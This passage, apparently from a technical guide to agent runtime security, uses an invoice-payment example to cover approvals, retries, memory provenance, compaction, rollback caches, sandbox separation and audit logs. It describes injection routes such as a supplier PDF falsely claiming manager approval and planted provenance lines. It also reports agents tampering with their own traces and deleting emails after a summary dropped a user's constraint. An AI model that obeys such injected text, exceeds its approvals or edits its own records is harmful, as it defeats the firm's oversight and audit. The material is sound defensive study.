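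The runtime may also be unable to write a record, perhaps because a disk is full. If it can't write the intent or claim, it should block the action. Nothing has happened yet, so blocking causes only a delay. Once the action has taken effect, the runtime can block only later work. Xu's full runtime refuses to mark an action as complete without saved evidence, and when Xu injected errors into writing that evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

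Xu leaves the choice between stopping and proceeding to policy, but says the runtime should make that choice explicit. For payments, stopping is the better default, because a payment wrongly marked "complete" would release the tasks that depend on it. A firm could reasonably let a read-only search continue without its record if it accepts the gap in the log.

With all its protections on, Xu's runtime handled about 42 operations a second on Linux, compared with 319 without them. A version that only refused invalid approvals also handled 319, so that check did not cause the slowdown. Xu built both the runtime and the target, and each platform's 7,513 trials reuse the same 24 cases, so neither the zeros nor the speeds predict a production system's results.

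### Idempotency keys and use counts

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) derives a call's idempotency key from selected input fields. If the same key arrives again within a set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns the first result without running again. For payments, both the fields and the period need to be chosen carefully. If the fields leave out the invoice number, the tool could treat two separate payments of the same amount to one supplier as a single payment. A retry after the period ends would run as a new request.

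The key has no effect if the receiver ignores it. *UndoBench* (2026) tested agents on calls that took effect but whose acknowledgements were lost. Blind retries duplicated the effect in 512 of 960 trials.

Some operations have built-in protection against running twice. When Xu's simpler runtimes retried after a lost response, every request to append an alert ran twice, but no request to move a case from one state to the next did, because the target checked for the case's old state, which the first request had already changed. Marking invoice 4711 as paid is therefore fairly safe to retry if the accounting system requires the invoice to still be pending, but sending a bank transfer has no such built-in protection.

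Keys also fail when the agent makes a new request instead of repeating the old one. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The authorization service issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent plans again and requests the same transfer. Since the first token is recorded as used, the service issues a second one, and the money is sent twice even though each token was used only once.

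In a test of three model families on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 24% after a delegation or restart. Every run had an uncertain outcome built in, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. It identifies an approval by the action, the event in which the user confirmed it, and a budget *b*, the number of permitted executions. The database allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation, so a second request finds the existing record. Each permitted use moves from issued to prepared to committed. A compare-and-set operation lets only one worker prepare it, and every retry carries the same key, derived from the record and the use. This gives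 a chain of limits:

effects ≤ admitted executions ≤ issued uses ≤ *b*

The first inequality holds only if the receiver honours the key. In tests with a receiver that did not, duplicate effects returned even though the ledger was correct. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records and transitions did as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from storing the count durably, not from the token's format.

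The count can fail in two ways. First, the runtime may not recognize that two differently written calls have the same effect. In a test with 324 equivalent pairs, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%. Second, the same confirmation may be counted twice. If the manager's screen reloads and a second click creates a new confirmation event, the ledger records two approvals.

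Neither an idempotency key nor a count of repeated calls catches an action that was wrong the first time. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined what agents did to outside systems while recovering from partly finished work. One third of the harmful recoveries involved deletions or wrong first-time writes. A detector of repeated calls misses these, and an idempotency key covers them only in part.

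### Approvals lost between steps

An approval can be correct when the manager gives it but still fail to control the action, because the runtime loses part of the approval before the action runs. Li and colleagues tested which parts matter. They recorded six real executions on three agent runtimes and derived 20 situations from them, including replays, late messages and revoked permissions. They tested each version of the checks in every situation, on each runtime with each of two databases, for a total of 120 cases per version. The complete version produced no unsafe effects in its 120 cases.

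Removing the binding to the exact execution attempt caused 12 unsafe effects, because a receipt from a replaced or different execution could authorize the current one. Making approvals reusable also caused 12, because replays then succeeded. Removing the freshness check caused six, because a permission that had been revoked and granted again looked as if it had never lapsed. Removing the reconciliation of late and conflicting status messages also caused six, and it prevented 12 valid actions from completing correctly. Removing the recovery of unknown outcomes caused no unsafe effects but left six valid actions unfinished.

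A separate database guard and an adapter based on another security design passed the same 120 cases, so the protection doesn't depend on WTB. All three rely on a cooperating receiver and truthful evidence from the runtime.

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing frameworks stop refused work and finish approved work. They used each framework's normal approval functions and checked the resulting business data directly.

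| What was lost | Transition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One of two approvals | Google ADK receives two parallel confirmations in one combined reply | One approved cancellation never ran, in all three tasks with each of three models |
| Work still to be done | CrewAI resumes after a pause at a parallel join or router | 336 of 672 approved effects never occurred |
| A condition on the approval | Another payment settles before Agno continues | Four of four transfers ran with each model, although the required reserve was gone |
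| A withdrawal | The user revises the request while Agno has a confirmation pending | The withdrawn transfer ran in four of four cases with each model |
| Remaining approved work | An Agno agent hands over to a specialist agent | None, one or seven omissions in 16 runs, depending on the model and set-up |
| A refusal | A public n8n workflow passes the decision to its next step | 4 of 59 workflows carried out the refused action |

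The CrewAI failure is easy to overlook because the framework had saved both the approval and the business data. However, its scheduler no longer listed the approved step as pending. After Deng and colleagues fixed this, all 672 approved effects occurred. In session S-2291, storing A-118 would likewise not be enough if a restart lost the record that the invoice still needed changing.

Three of the four n8n workflows never checked the manager's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then wrote the status "Approved". All four had an approval step, so a reviewer who looked only for that step would have passed them.

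In a separate test, the models themselves did fairly well, completing 293 of 300 approved cases and carrying out none of the 300 refused actions. Deng and colleagues say their results do not estimate how common these failures are in deployment. They chose cases in which they expected trouble, and the CrewAI runs repeat only 42 source proposals. The rate of 4 in 59 also does not apply to n8n workflows generally, because they selected 100 workflows with approval paths they could interpret and could compare only 59 of them.

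### What a stored "passed" proves

A stored "passed" result proves only that a named check ran on named inputs and passed. For invoice 4711, EXACT means that the recorded changes to the registered tables matched *A* at the profile's level of detail. It does not prove that the supplier was genuine, that the manager read the invoice, or that *A* was the right target.

EffectMatch doesn't cover effects outside its observation boundary. If another program later reads a paid invoice and sends an email, the email may not belong to any execution that EffectMatch observed. Zhang and colleagues tested five representative classes of PostgreSQL configuration, and their method assumes that administrators leave roles and functions unchanged during an operation. Their GitHub test reads back five fields of an issue, such as its title and labels. Matching fields show the issue's state at that moment, but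 not who changed it or what else the request caused.

A verdict is less useful when an action cannot be reversed. In one test, a remote service added an unapproved effect. EffectMatch classified the result as DIVERGED and stopped the dependent task in all 20 runs, but the effect remained each time. Reversing it would be a new action that needs its own approval, and the reversal might only be partial. For example, refunding a purchase returns the money but does not destroy a credential that came with it (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*).

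One design deals with actions that give the agent new powers. An approved request for a read-only cloud machine may return one with administrator access, even though the order, price and delivery receipt are all correct. The runtime therefore quarantines whatever resource the provider returns, uses the provider's own data to determine what the resource can do, and decides separately whether the agent may use it. This works only if the provider's data is authentic and the agent has no other way to reach the resource.

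Using a model as a validator requires particular caution. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol descriptions of 38 pairs of operations before execution. One operation in each pair was clean and the other had a hidden effect, but their descriptions were identical. The model allowed eight pairs and withheld 30, so it let through eight hidden effects and held up 30 clean operations. A better model would face the same trade-off because it couldn't tell the operations apart from their descriptions. Checking after execution distinguished the clean operation from the one with a hidden effect in all 38 pairs.

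A model with enough information can still change its verdict when the format of that information changes. Li and colleagues presented the same facts about permissions to two models in two formats and asked whether to publish a file. In eight cases where publication was unauthorized, changing the format raised one model's unsafe proposals from one to six. The other model's fell from eight to none, mostly because it stopped giving a usable answer. Deng and colleagues also had models label their results, and the models' agreement on the severity of failures was only about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If a model helps validate payments, the runtime should store each "passed" verdict with the model version and the exact text the model read, since the same facts in another format might have produced a different answer.

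## Protecting session state from the agent and from injected content

The stored facts these checks rely on can become false during a session. Shah and Kathrotia describe three ways a runtime can corrupt information as it moves between stores: it may admit content without checking it, lose part of the content while rewriting it, or restore only part of an earlier state. Their analysis assumes the store is protected, but developers have to build that protection themselves, so the table also includes direct writes to the store.

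| Route | What could happen in session S-2291 | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text poses as an approval | The supplier's PDF contains "Approved by the manager, A-118" | Accept approvals only from the finance application's record |
| Unverified memory write | The agent saves a new bank account from the PDF | Store the source with the note and check it before any payment |
| Summary drops a constraint | "Change no invoice except 4711" disappears from the prompt | Keep the constraint outside the prompt and enforce it in code |
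| Consolidation removes the source | "The PDF gives account X" becomes "The supplier's account is X" | Store an authority label with each memory |
| Incomplete rollback | Text from an abandoned step still influences the model | Restore or rebuild the model server's cache too |
| Direct write | The agent edits a snapshot, a settings file or the log | Put these files where the agent has no write access |

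Most of these controls don't need a language model. Shah and Kathrotia tested their own middleware on 240 constructed runs, half of which contained a fault. Fixed checks, such as comparing identifiers before and after a summary, detected 91.7% of the faulty runs and raised no false alarms. They missed only cases where a summary dropped a paraphrased constraint but kept every identifier. Adding model-based checks raised detection to 98.3%, while a log of tool calls alone detected 16.7%. Because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the checks, these rates may not hold for faults they did not anticipate.

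### Labels for untrusted text and memory

A provenance label records where a piece of content came from and how much the runtime trusts it. Shah and Kathrotia give each piece an integrity label for how trustworthy its source is and a confidentiality label for how sensitive it is. The runtime has to assign both labels based on how the content arrived, because the content itself can include false information about its origin.

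In an experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, a rule checker relied on statements in tool output about where the content came from. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this. In session S-2291, the runtime has a record of calling the PDF reader, so it labels everything in the result as supplier text, including a sentence that names the finance application as its source.

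The label also has to stay with the text when the agent saves it to memory. In work by Zou and colleagues, a web agent saved instructions from one manipulated product page and later recalled them on other websites. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) shows that an attacker can falsify an agent's remembered reasoning as well as its stored facts. The runtime should therefore record the source and writer of every memory, including the agent's explanations of its earlier decisions.

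Testing an entry before saving it helps but does not replace the label. Code can pass its tests and still contain a vulnerability, and a note about a supplier usually has no test. The runtime also needs a way to revoke entries that are no longer true. Shah and Kathrotia cite research by Zhou and colleagues in which agents with append-only memories did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

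### Constraints lost in compaction

A side constraint, such as "Change no invoice except 4711", limits how an agent may carry out a task but does not change the goal. The task can continue without the constraint, so a summary that omits it may look complete.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not authorize deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had omitted the constraint.

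The 17% figure that Shah and Kathrotia report is an average from a larger test in the same paper. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 handwritten constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research runs, compacted each one, and checked whether the result still contained the constraint. Results varied widely around that average. Two methods that don't write summaries, one of which keeps only the five latest turns, retained none of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer sessions, retained from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of session.

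The main test was also demanding, because the constraint appeared only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues shortened the tool-using sessions to 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. However, the problem affects real constraints as well as artificial ones. When they compacted coding sessions containing 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, no method retained more than 28.6% of them.

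Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the user's constraints in a separate list. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies out any constraints, and the runtime appends the list to each summary. The list retained over 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of session. On two-choice questions about what to do next, compliance rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to at least 93%. Since the supplier's PDF is not a user message, its text can't add anything to the list. Shah and Kathrotia also propose that the runtime check each summary against the list and block or repair it if a constraint is missing.

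Another option is to avoid summaries where possible. Shah and Kathrotia cite work by Lindenbauer and colleagues, who replaced old tool results with placeholders on a coding benchmark. Agents solved as many tasks as they did with summaries, at lower cost.

An agent may violate a constraint that is still in its prompt. When Wang and colleagues repeated the email constraint immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The runtime can enforce the rule about invoice 4711 by refusing any other invoice number. But in a study by Yan that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the runtime.

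### Authority lost in consolidation

Consolidation turns a session's history into short notes for later use. Suppose a supplier's PDF gives a new bank account, X. A careful note would say that the account came from the PDF. If the note says only that the supplier's account is X, the agent in a later session can't distinguish this claim from one the finance department has confirmed.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure authority collapse. The stored note appears to permit uses that its source did not, even though the claim in it may well be true.

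Researchers built 350 pairs of session histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, while in the other it comes only from a source that can't authorize a later action, such as a third-party report. They gave the histories to seven models under seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one memory gained authority that its source did not have.

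The problem was widespread, but its rate varied from 2.6% to 44.3% of cases among the 48 affected combinations and averaged 17.8% across all 49. The remaining combination avoided it only because it stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims. Zhan and colleagues tested the instructions in a shared experimental setup instead of running the complete memory products, which may have other safeguards.

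Each model then received a stored claim and a task that required it. With no information about the source, the models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorized it and 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they evidently could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the note's text lowered unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. A separate authority label lowered them to 5.8%, and using both the label and the named source lowered them to 2.7%. Authorized actions stayed near 54% in both conditions with labels.

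A trust label has to apply to a particular claim. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest trust level of any eligible source in the session, unauthorized actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorized ones. The accounts agent would have the same problem if one supplier PDF made its whole session summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted turns separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

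The label also has to reflect what the source of the data can establish. The accounting system can show that invoice 4711 is pending, but not that the manager wants it paid.

Shah and Kathrotia report that storing authority labels eliminated unauthorized actions in one complete pipeline, where a model identified the message behind each memory and fixed code turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while authorized ones barely changed, from 139 to 140. In the wider test, however, GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases when the note had a correct label but did not name the source. A runtime can avoid relying on the model's interpretation by reading the label in code and refusing unauthorized payments.

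### Text that survives a rollback

When a runtime abandons part of a session, it removes the corresponding messages from the transcript, but they may still influence the model through the key/value (KV) cache. The server running the model stores intermediate results in this cache to avoid processing the same text again. If the server keeps using the old cache after a rollback, the model continues from text that the runtime has discarded.

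In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient after an abandoned part of the session had named someone else. In each comparison, the model received the same new text and only the cache differed. Models chose the unapproved recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache, although that name appeared nowhere in the request, and in none with a cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript.

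Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three failed in none, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Abandoned text that only mentioned the other recipient changed 7 of 21 decisions, compared with 10 of 21 for an explicit instruction. When Zhang and Yang replaced the other recipient's name with neutral text of the same length, the effect disappeared, which rules out the length of the cached text as the cause.

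The failure requires a server that keeps a session's cache across the rollback. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request don't have this problem. Zhang and Yang also found that the rollback function of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, restored the transcript but left the old cache in use. They draw no conclusion about commercial services that hide their caches.

Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the rollback point, and restoring an earlier copy each fixed the problem. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which cache belongs to which snapshot so the runtime can check that they match. If the provider hides the cache, the runtime can resend the whole prompt in a way that prevents cache reuse.

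The tool in Zhang and Yang's experiment sent the file to whatever recipient the model supplied. A runtime that checked the recipient against an approved one would have blocked the wrong delivery, even with the old cache in place. Cleaning the cache and checking the recipient therefore protect against different parts of the failure.

A complete rollback must also undo uncommitted memory writes and mark abandoned messages in the session history so that nothing reloads them.

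### Separating the agent from the stores

None of these controls is reliable if the agent can edit the files they depend on. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz et al., preprint, September 2026) reports that agents can alter the local records of their own sessions. Settings files need protection too. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites a flaw in a coding agent that let settings planted in a code repository run when the agent opened the repository.

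The remedy is privilege separation, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. There are several degrees of it.

| Separation | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Different operating-system accounts for the agent's tools and the stores | The agent's shell or file tool editing the stores | Changes by anyone who gains administrator rights on the machine |
| A separate process that alone can write to the stores | Arbitrary changes, because the process accepts only proposals and new records | The same, and misuse of faults in that process |
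| A separate host | Changes by someone who controls the agent's whole machine | False requests through the permitted interface, or an attack on the second host |

A reasonable minimum for the accounts agent is to run its tools in a sandbox under their own account, with none of the stores mounted in it. The runtime stays outside the sandbox and sends changes to a state service. That service accepts proposals and returns the current state, but has no command for overwriting a value.

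The log needs an append-only interface. In a database, the runtime's account can have permission to insert and read records but not to update or delete them, though an administrator can still override this restriction. Shah and Kathrotia also leave open how to handle an agent that acts through an unlogged channel and an attacker who floods the log with events.

Separation fails if the sandbox contains a password for the store. The agent could then connect as the runtime and make changes that look legitimate. The sandbox must not contain the accounting system's password either.

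### Off-host authorization in aiAuthZ

Kodathala's aiAuthZ moves the authorization decision to a gateway on infrastructure that the agent has no credentials for. The agent cannot read or change the gateway's rules.

When a user sends a message, their software attaches a keyed hash that covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a random value called a nonce. The gateway verifies the hash and, by default, rejects messages whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. It accepts each nonce only once, so nobody can resend a captured message. It then ties the session to that user, and every later tool call must reference the most recent verified message. An attacker can write in a supplier's PDF that the manager approved a payment, but can't produce a valid hash without the manager's key.

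For each tool call, the gateway checks whether the user's role permits that tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the call exceeds a rate limit. Argument rules can restrict file paths, web addresses and recipients. The gateway decides before the action takes effect and records the decision in a hash-chained log. It also stores the passwords for outside services. The agent refers to a password by name, and the gateway inserts the actual password only after allowing the call.

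By default, the gateway decides whether to allow a call but the runtime executes it, so the agent can bypass the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools of two runtimes switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala therefore provides a program that checks the runtime's settings for overlapping tools, and a network configuration that makes the gateway the agent's only route out. The third measure, keeping passwords on the gateway, is the strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no password to use.

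In tests with 15 models and eight attack scenarios, the models that completed every scenario refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen because the rules denied the caller those tools.

A comparison on nine cases is more informative about the value of verifying users. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the five it missed, someone posed as the owner and requested a tool that the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala, the system's only author, wrote both versions, so an independent test would be valuable.

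Verifying the user doesn't help when the agent follows injected instructions within that user's own session. In a banking benchmark, calls prompted by injected instructions ran under the user's identity, so the gateway had to rely on a list of known payees. It blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. In session S-2291, the narrow scope of approval A-118 provides similar protection.

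### A test from inside the sandbox

A reviewer can test the separation by checking whether anything inside the agent's sandbox can write to the protected stores. The test should run on a copy of the deployment with harmless data.

1. List every place that holds authoritative state, snapshots, settings, policy, memory or audit records.
2. Start a session with the agent's usual account, tools, environment variables and network access.
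3. Using each tool in turn, try to add, change and delete a test entry in each store. Include database tools and outside tool servers as well as the shell.
4. Search the sandbox for passwords or tokens that would permit the same changes.
5. Inspect the stores from a trusted account. An error message inside the sandbox does not prove that nothing changed.

| Store | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Authoritative state | The agent can submit proposals but can't write values |
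| Snapshots | No write access |
| Settings and policy | No write access |
| Audit log | No write access; the runtime can add records but can't change or delete them |
| Persistent memory | The agent can write notes but can't choose or change their provenance labels |

The runtime fails the test if even one write to a protected store succeeds. A pass covers only the tools and paths that the reviewer tried, so the firm should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or changes a permission.

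### Snapshots and history outside the runtime

To resume from a snapshot, the runtime rebuilds program objects from stored bytes using a serializer, the code that converts objects to bytes and back. If the bytes can determine which objects the serializer builds, a modified snapshot may run code inside the runtime, where the agent's sandbox does not apply.

LangGraph has had two published flaws of this kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one of them and lists its severity as high. The default serializer could run code when it loaded data saved in one of its formats. GCVE's *GHSA-WWQV-P2PP-99H5* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of the snapshot library fixed the flaw by no longer rebuilding custom objects saved in that format.

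OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the later flaw. Someone who could already modify stored snapshots might be able to run code when the runtime loaded them. The June 2026 entry rates the flaw as medium, partly because such access would usually be a serious incident in itself. That reasoning is weaker if the agent's own file tool can write to the snapshot directory. Version 4.1.1 fixes the flaw.

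OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* adds that all of LangGraph's own snapshot stores used the affected serializer by default. Code run through the flaw could also expose the runtime's secrets and reach other systems. Besides installing the fixed version, developers should keep snapshots out of the agent's reach and prefer a format that can represent only plain data.

A keyed hash adds protection if the runtime checks it before parsing the snapshot and the key stays outside the sandbox. The hash does not stop someone from supplying an old but genuine snapshot in which A-118 is still unused, so the runtime must also compare the snapshot's session and version with its own authoritative state and take use counts from that state.

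In some applications, a browser or other client program stores the conversation history and returns all of it with each request. Whoever controls the client can alter earlier messages, including tool results. It is safer for the server to store the history and accept only a session identifier and the new message. If the client must store the history, the server can attach a keyed hash that covers the text, the session and the version, and reject any copy that is altered or out of date.

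A model provider can protect a model's reasoning in the same way, by signing or encrypting the reasoning items that a client returns with its next request. A valid signature would show that an item came back unchanged, but not that the reasoning was sound or that the accompanying tool results were genuine.

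## What an audit record must contain

Denying the agent access to the log protects only the information the runtime records there. Suppose the accounts agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, and six months later an auditor asks whether it was allowed to. If the log contains only a tool name and the word "success", nobody can answer, however well the firm has protected the file. A developer should first identify the questions an auditor will ask, then choose the fields needed to answer them.

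### The auditor's five questions

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding that the action complies with or violates a stated policy, *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* is the protection of the supporting record. Each part depends on one dimension of auditability.

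| Dimension | Auditor's question | Fields needed for invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Tool, arguments, result, time |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals, approvals, restarts |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Policy version, approval, results of checks |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Accounts department, agent, tool, approving manager |
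| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Hash of the previous record, signature |

A log can do well on one dimension and badly on another, so Nian and colleagues define separate measures. For action recoverability, the coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action, averaged across those actions. Suppose session S-2291 had ten relevant actions and the log shows nine. Reconstructing each action takes four fields (tool, arguments, result and time), but the log records only the tool and time. Coverage is 9/10 = 0.9, while fidelity is 2/4 = 0.5. Without the arguments, an auditor could see that the agent changed an invoice's status, but not which invoice.

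Lifecycle coverage also needs two measures: the share of a session's phases that the log records, and the number of steps in the phases it omits. The second is needed because a log that lacks one phase in ten could be missing a single step or a thousand. Policy checkability is the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the log. Responsibility attribution is the share of actions that the auditor can trace back to the person or organization that started the task. Evidence integrity uses the four-level scale from none to signed.

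A firm has to set its own minimum for each measure, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on which values are sufficient. They also haven't yet audited any deployed system along all five dimensions.

### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

Some rules are structural, meaning a program can check them against recorded fields. The result of such a check is comply, violate or undecidable, which Nian and colleagues write as ⊥. Their central proposition is that a rule is undecidable from the log if at least one field it requires is missing from the records of every step that could have supplied it.

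The proof is short. To decide the rule, the auditor needs every field in *F* to appear somewhere in the records of *S*. The missing field appears in none of them, so the auditor can't decide the rule. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but its consequence is serious because a field left out of the record format affects every session the firm has logged.

Take the rule "The agent may mark an invoice as paid only if a manager approved that change beforehand". Several logs could record the same payment:

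- The log has the arguments and time of every status change but no approvals. The rule is undecidable for every payment, whether there are ten or ten million.
- The log adds the field "approved: yes". This still doesn't show who approved the payment, or which change they approved.
- The log names approval A-118, the manager and the approved change, but not when the manager decided. The manager might have approved the payment afterwards.
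- The log also shows that the manager approved at 09:02 and that the status changed at 09:14. The auditor can now decide that the payment complied.

The proposition requires every field for either verdict, which is sometimes too strict. If the finance application has a complete list of approvals and none of them covers invoice 4711, the payment broke the rule regardless of when it happened.

The approval field should also name the system that issued the approval. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent sends two emails. The record of one names a grant, while the record of the other contains only a user's confirmation in the agent's chat window. Both would justify "approved: yes", but an auditor can check only the grant against a record kept elsewhere, in the authorization server's own log.

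Better fields in the audit record don't help with rules that take judgement to apply. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

### The six parts of a record

Shah and Kathrotia propose one record format for every point at which the runtime moves information between stores. It has six parts:

1. **Position:** the kind of event, the session and step, the runtime's timestamp, and the hash of the previous record.
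2. **Actor and authority:** the component that acted, the principal it acted for, the approval or permission it used, and how many times the runtime has used that approval.
3. **Inputs:** an identifier, a hash and provenance labels for each piece of content that went in.
4. **Outputs:** the same information for what came out, with pointers to any full text stored elsewhere.
5. **Checks and constraints:** each check and its result, whether code or a model performed it, the user's constraints, any duties still outstanding, and details specific to the event.
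6. **Snapshot links:** for actions and rollbacks, the saved copies of the environment, transcript and memory, together with the matching cache on the model server.

The record should include the agent's outstanding duties because an agent can also break a rule by doing nothing. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark in which agents failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden. An auditor can't detect such an omission from a list of actions unless the log also shows what the agent was supposed to do.

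The runtime writes a record at eight points:

| Recording point | What happens | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or document enters the prompt | Its source, labels and hash, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The runtime loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | A hash of each, and which control enforces each rule |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | Constraints and identifiers kept or lost, and where the full text is |
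| Memory write | The agent saves a note | The writer, the source, the label and any verification |
| Consolidation | The runtime merges older notes | The original notes, the new label, and any notes replaced or revoked |
| Action | A tool changes something outside the runtime | The tool, arguments, approval, use count and time |
| Rollback | The session returns to an earlier point | The snapshots and cache restored, and effects that remain |
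| Delegation | The agent gives a task to another agent | The task, the permissions passed on and the result returned |

The input and output identifiers connect these records. Suppose a later session pays money into the bank account listed in the supplier's PDF. An auditor can follow the action record's inputs to a note that the runtime loaded from memory. The record of that note's memory write leads back to the observation, whose label shows that the account number came from the supplier.

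### A complete record for invoice 4711

The following record covers the successful status change that the accounts agent requested as proposal P-31. It shortens the hashes and records the approval claim, the call and the commit as one step. A runtime that saves these separately would write a record for each.

| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Record and kind | 41, action |
| | Session and step | S-2291, step 14 |
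| | Time (UTC) | 6 October 2026; request sent 09:14:22.318, reply received 09:14:22.741 |
| | Hash of record 40 | 7be0…51 |
| Actor and authority | Acting component | Runtime 3.2, carrying out proposal P-31 |
| | Agent and model | Accounts agent 1.8, model M-5 |
| | Principal | Accounts department |
| | Approval | A-118 from the finance application: invoice 4711, pending → paid; approved by user 207 at 09:02:40 |
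| | Uses of A-118 | 0 of 1 before, 1 of 1 after |
| Inputs | Task message | Item 1, hash 19fa…c3, user, trusted |
| | Invoice PDF | Item 6, hash e204…8b, supplier, untrusted |
| | Status query | Item 12, hash 5d77…0e, accounting system, "pending" |
| Outputs | Reply to the change | Item 15, hash a3c8…94, accounting system, full text in the content store |
| Checks and constraints | Tool and arguments | set_invoice_status; invoice: 4711; status: paid |
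| | Request key and receipt | S-2291-4711-paid; accounting entry 90317 |
| | Policy | Payment rules, version 12 |
| | Checks before the action, by code | Approval matches arguments; approval unused; invoice pending: all passed |
| | Validation result, by code | EXACT: approved and observed outcomes both contain only "invoice 4711, pending → paid" |
| | User constraint | "Change no invoice except 4711": met |
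| Snapshot links | Authoritative state | Version 7 before, version 8 after |
| | Snapshot and cache | Snapshot 7; the model provider does not expose its cache |

Shah and Kathrotia do not mention the policy version or the version of the authoritative state when they describe the six parts. The invoice record includes both because a "passed" result is hard to interpret without them. If the firm adopts version 13 of its payment rules next month, the auditor will need to know that the runtime applied version 12. The state versions let the auditor replay the history up to version 7 and repeat the checks on the same facts. The accounting entry number lets someone look up the payment in the accounting system's own records.

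The runtime should write an equally detailed record when it refuses a proposal. For P-32, the record would show state version 8 both before and after, no accounting entry, and the result "refused: names version 7, current version is 8".

### What logs usually leave out

Many existing logs would contain only a few rows of this record. Nian and colleagues write that current traces rarely show retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as separate phases. According to an audit architecture proposed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, existing mechanisms often capture isolated events but do not consistently represent delegation, the user's intent or changes in authorization.

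Each omission leaves a different question open:

- Without refused attempts, nobody can see that the agent asked to pay invoice 4711 twice.
- Without retries, two requests for one payment may look like two payments.
- Without approvals and timestamps, a rule checker can only flag every action of a risky type, including those a manager approved.
- Without delegation records, an auditor sees which agent called a service but not which agent gave it the task.
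- Without compaction records, an auditor may see the agent change the wrong invoice but not that a summary had dropped the user's constraint.

Shah and Kathrotia examined two recent systems that protect agent logs with hashes. Both systems focus on tool calls, and neither description mentions records of compaction or memory consolidation.

A missing record is also ambiguous. If session S-2291 contains no compaction record, compaction may not have happened, or the runtime may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, though they consider the measurement problem unsolved. A closing record that counts each type of event would help too, because an auditor can test an explicit count of zero compactions.

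An auditor can reconstruct only some of the information missing from a record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that places hidden statistical marks in the text each agent generates. With no other log, an auditor holding the keys could assign 82–87% of the tokens in a combined document to the right agent. The method can't recover an approval or an argument that nobody recorded.

### OpenTelemetry and the IETF drafts

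A firm could try to meet these requirements with a standard format, such as OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release.

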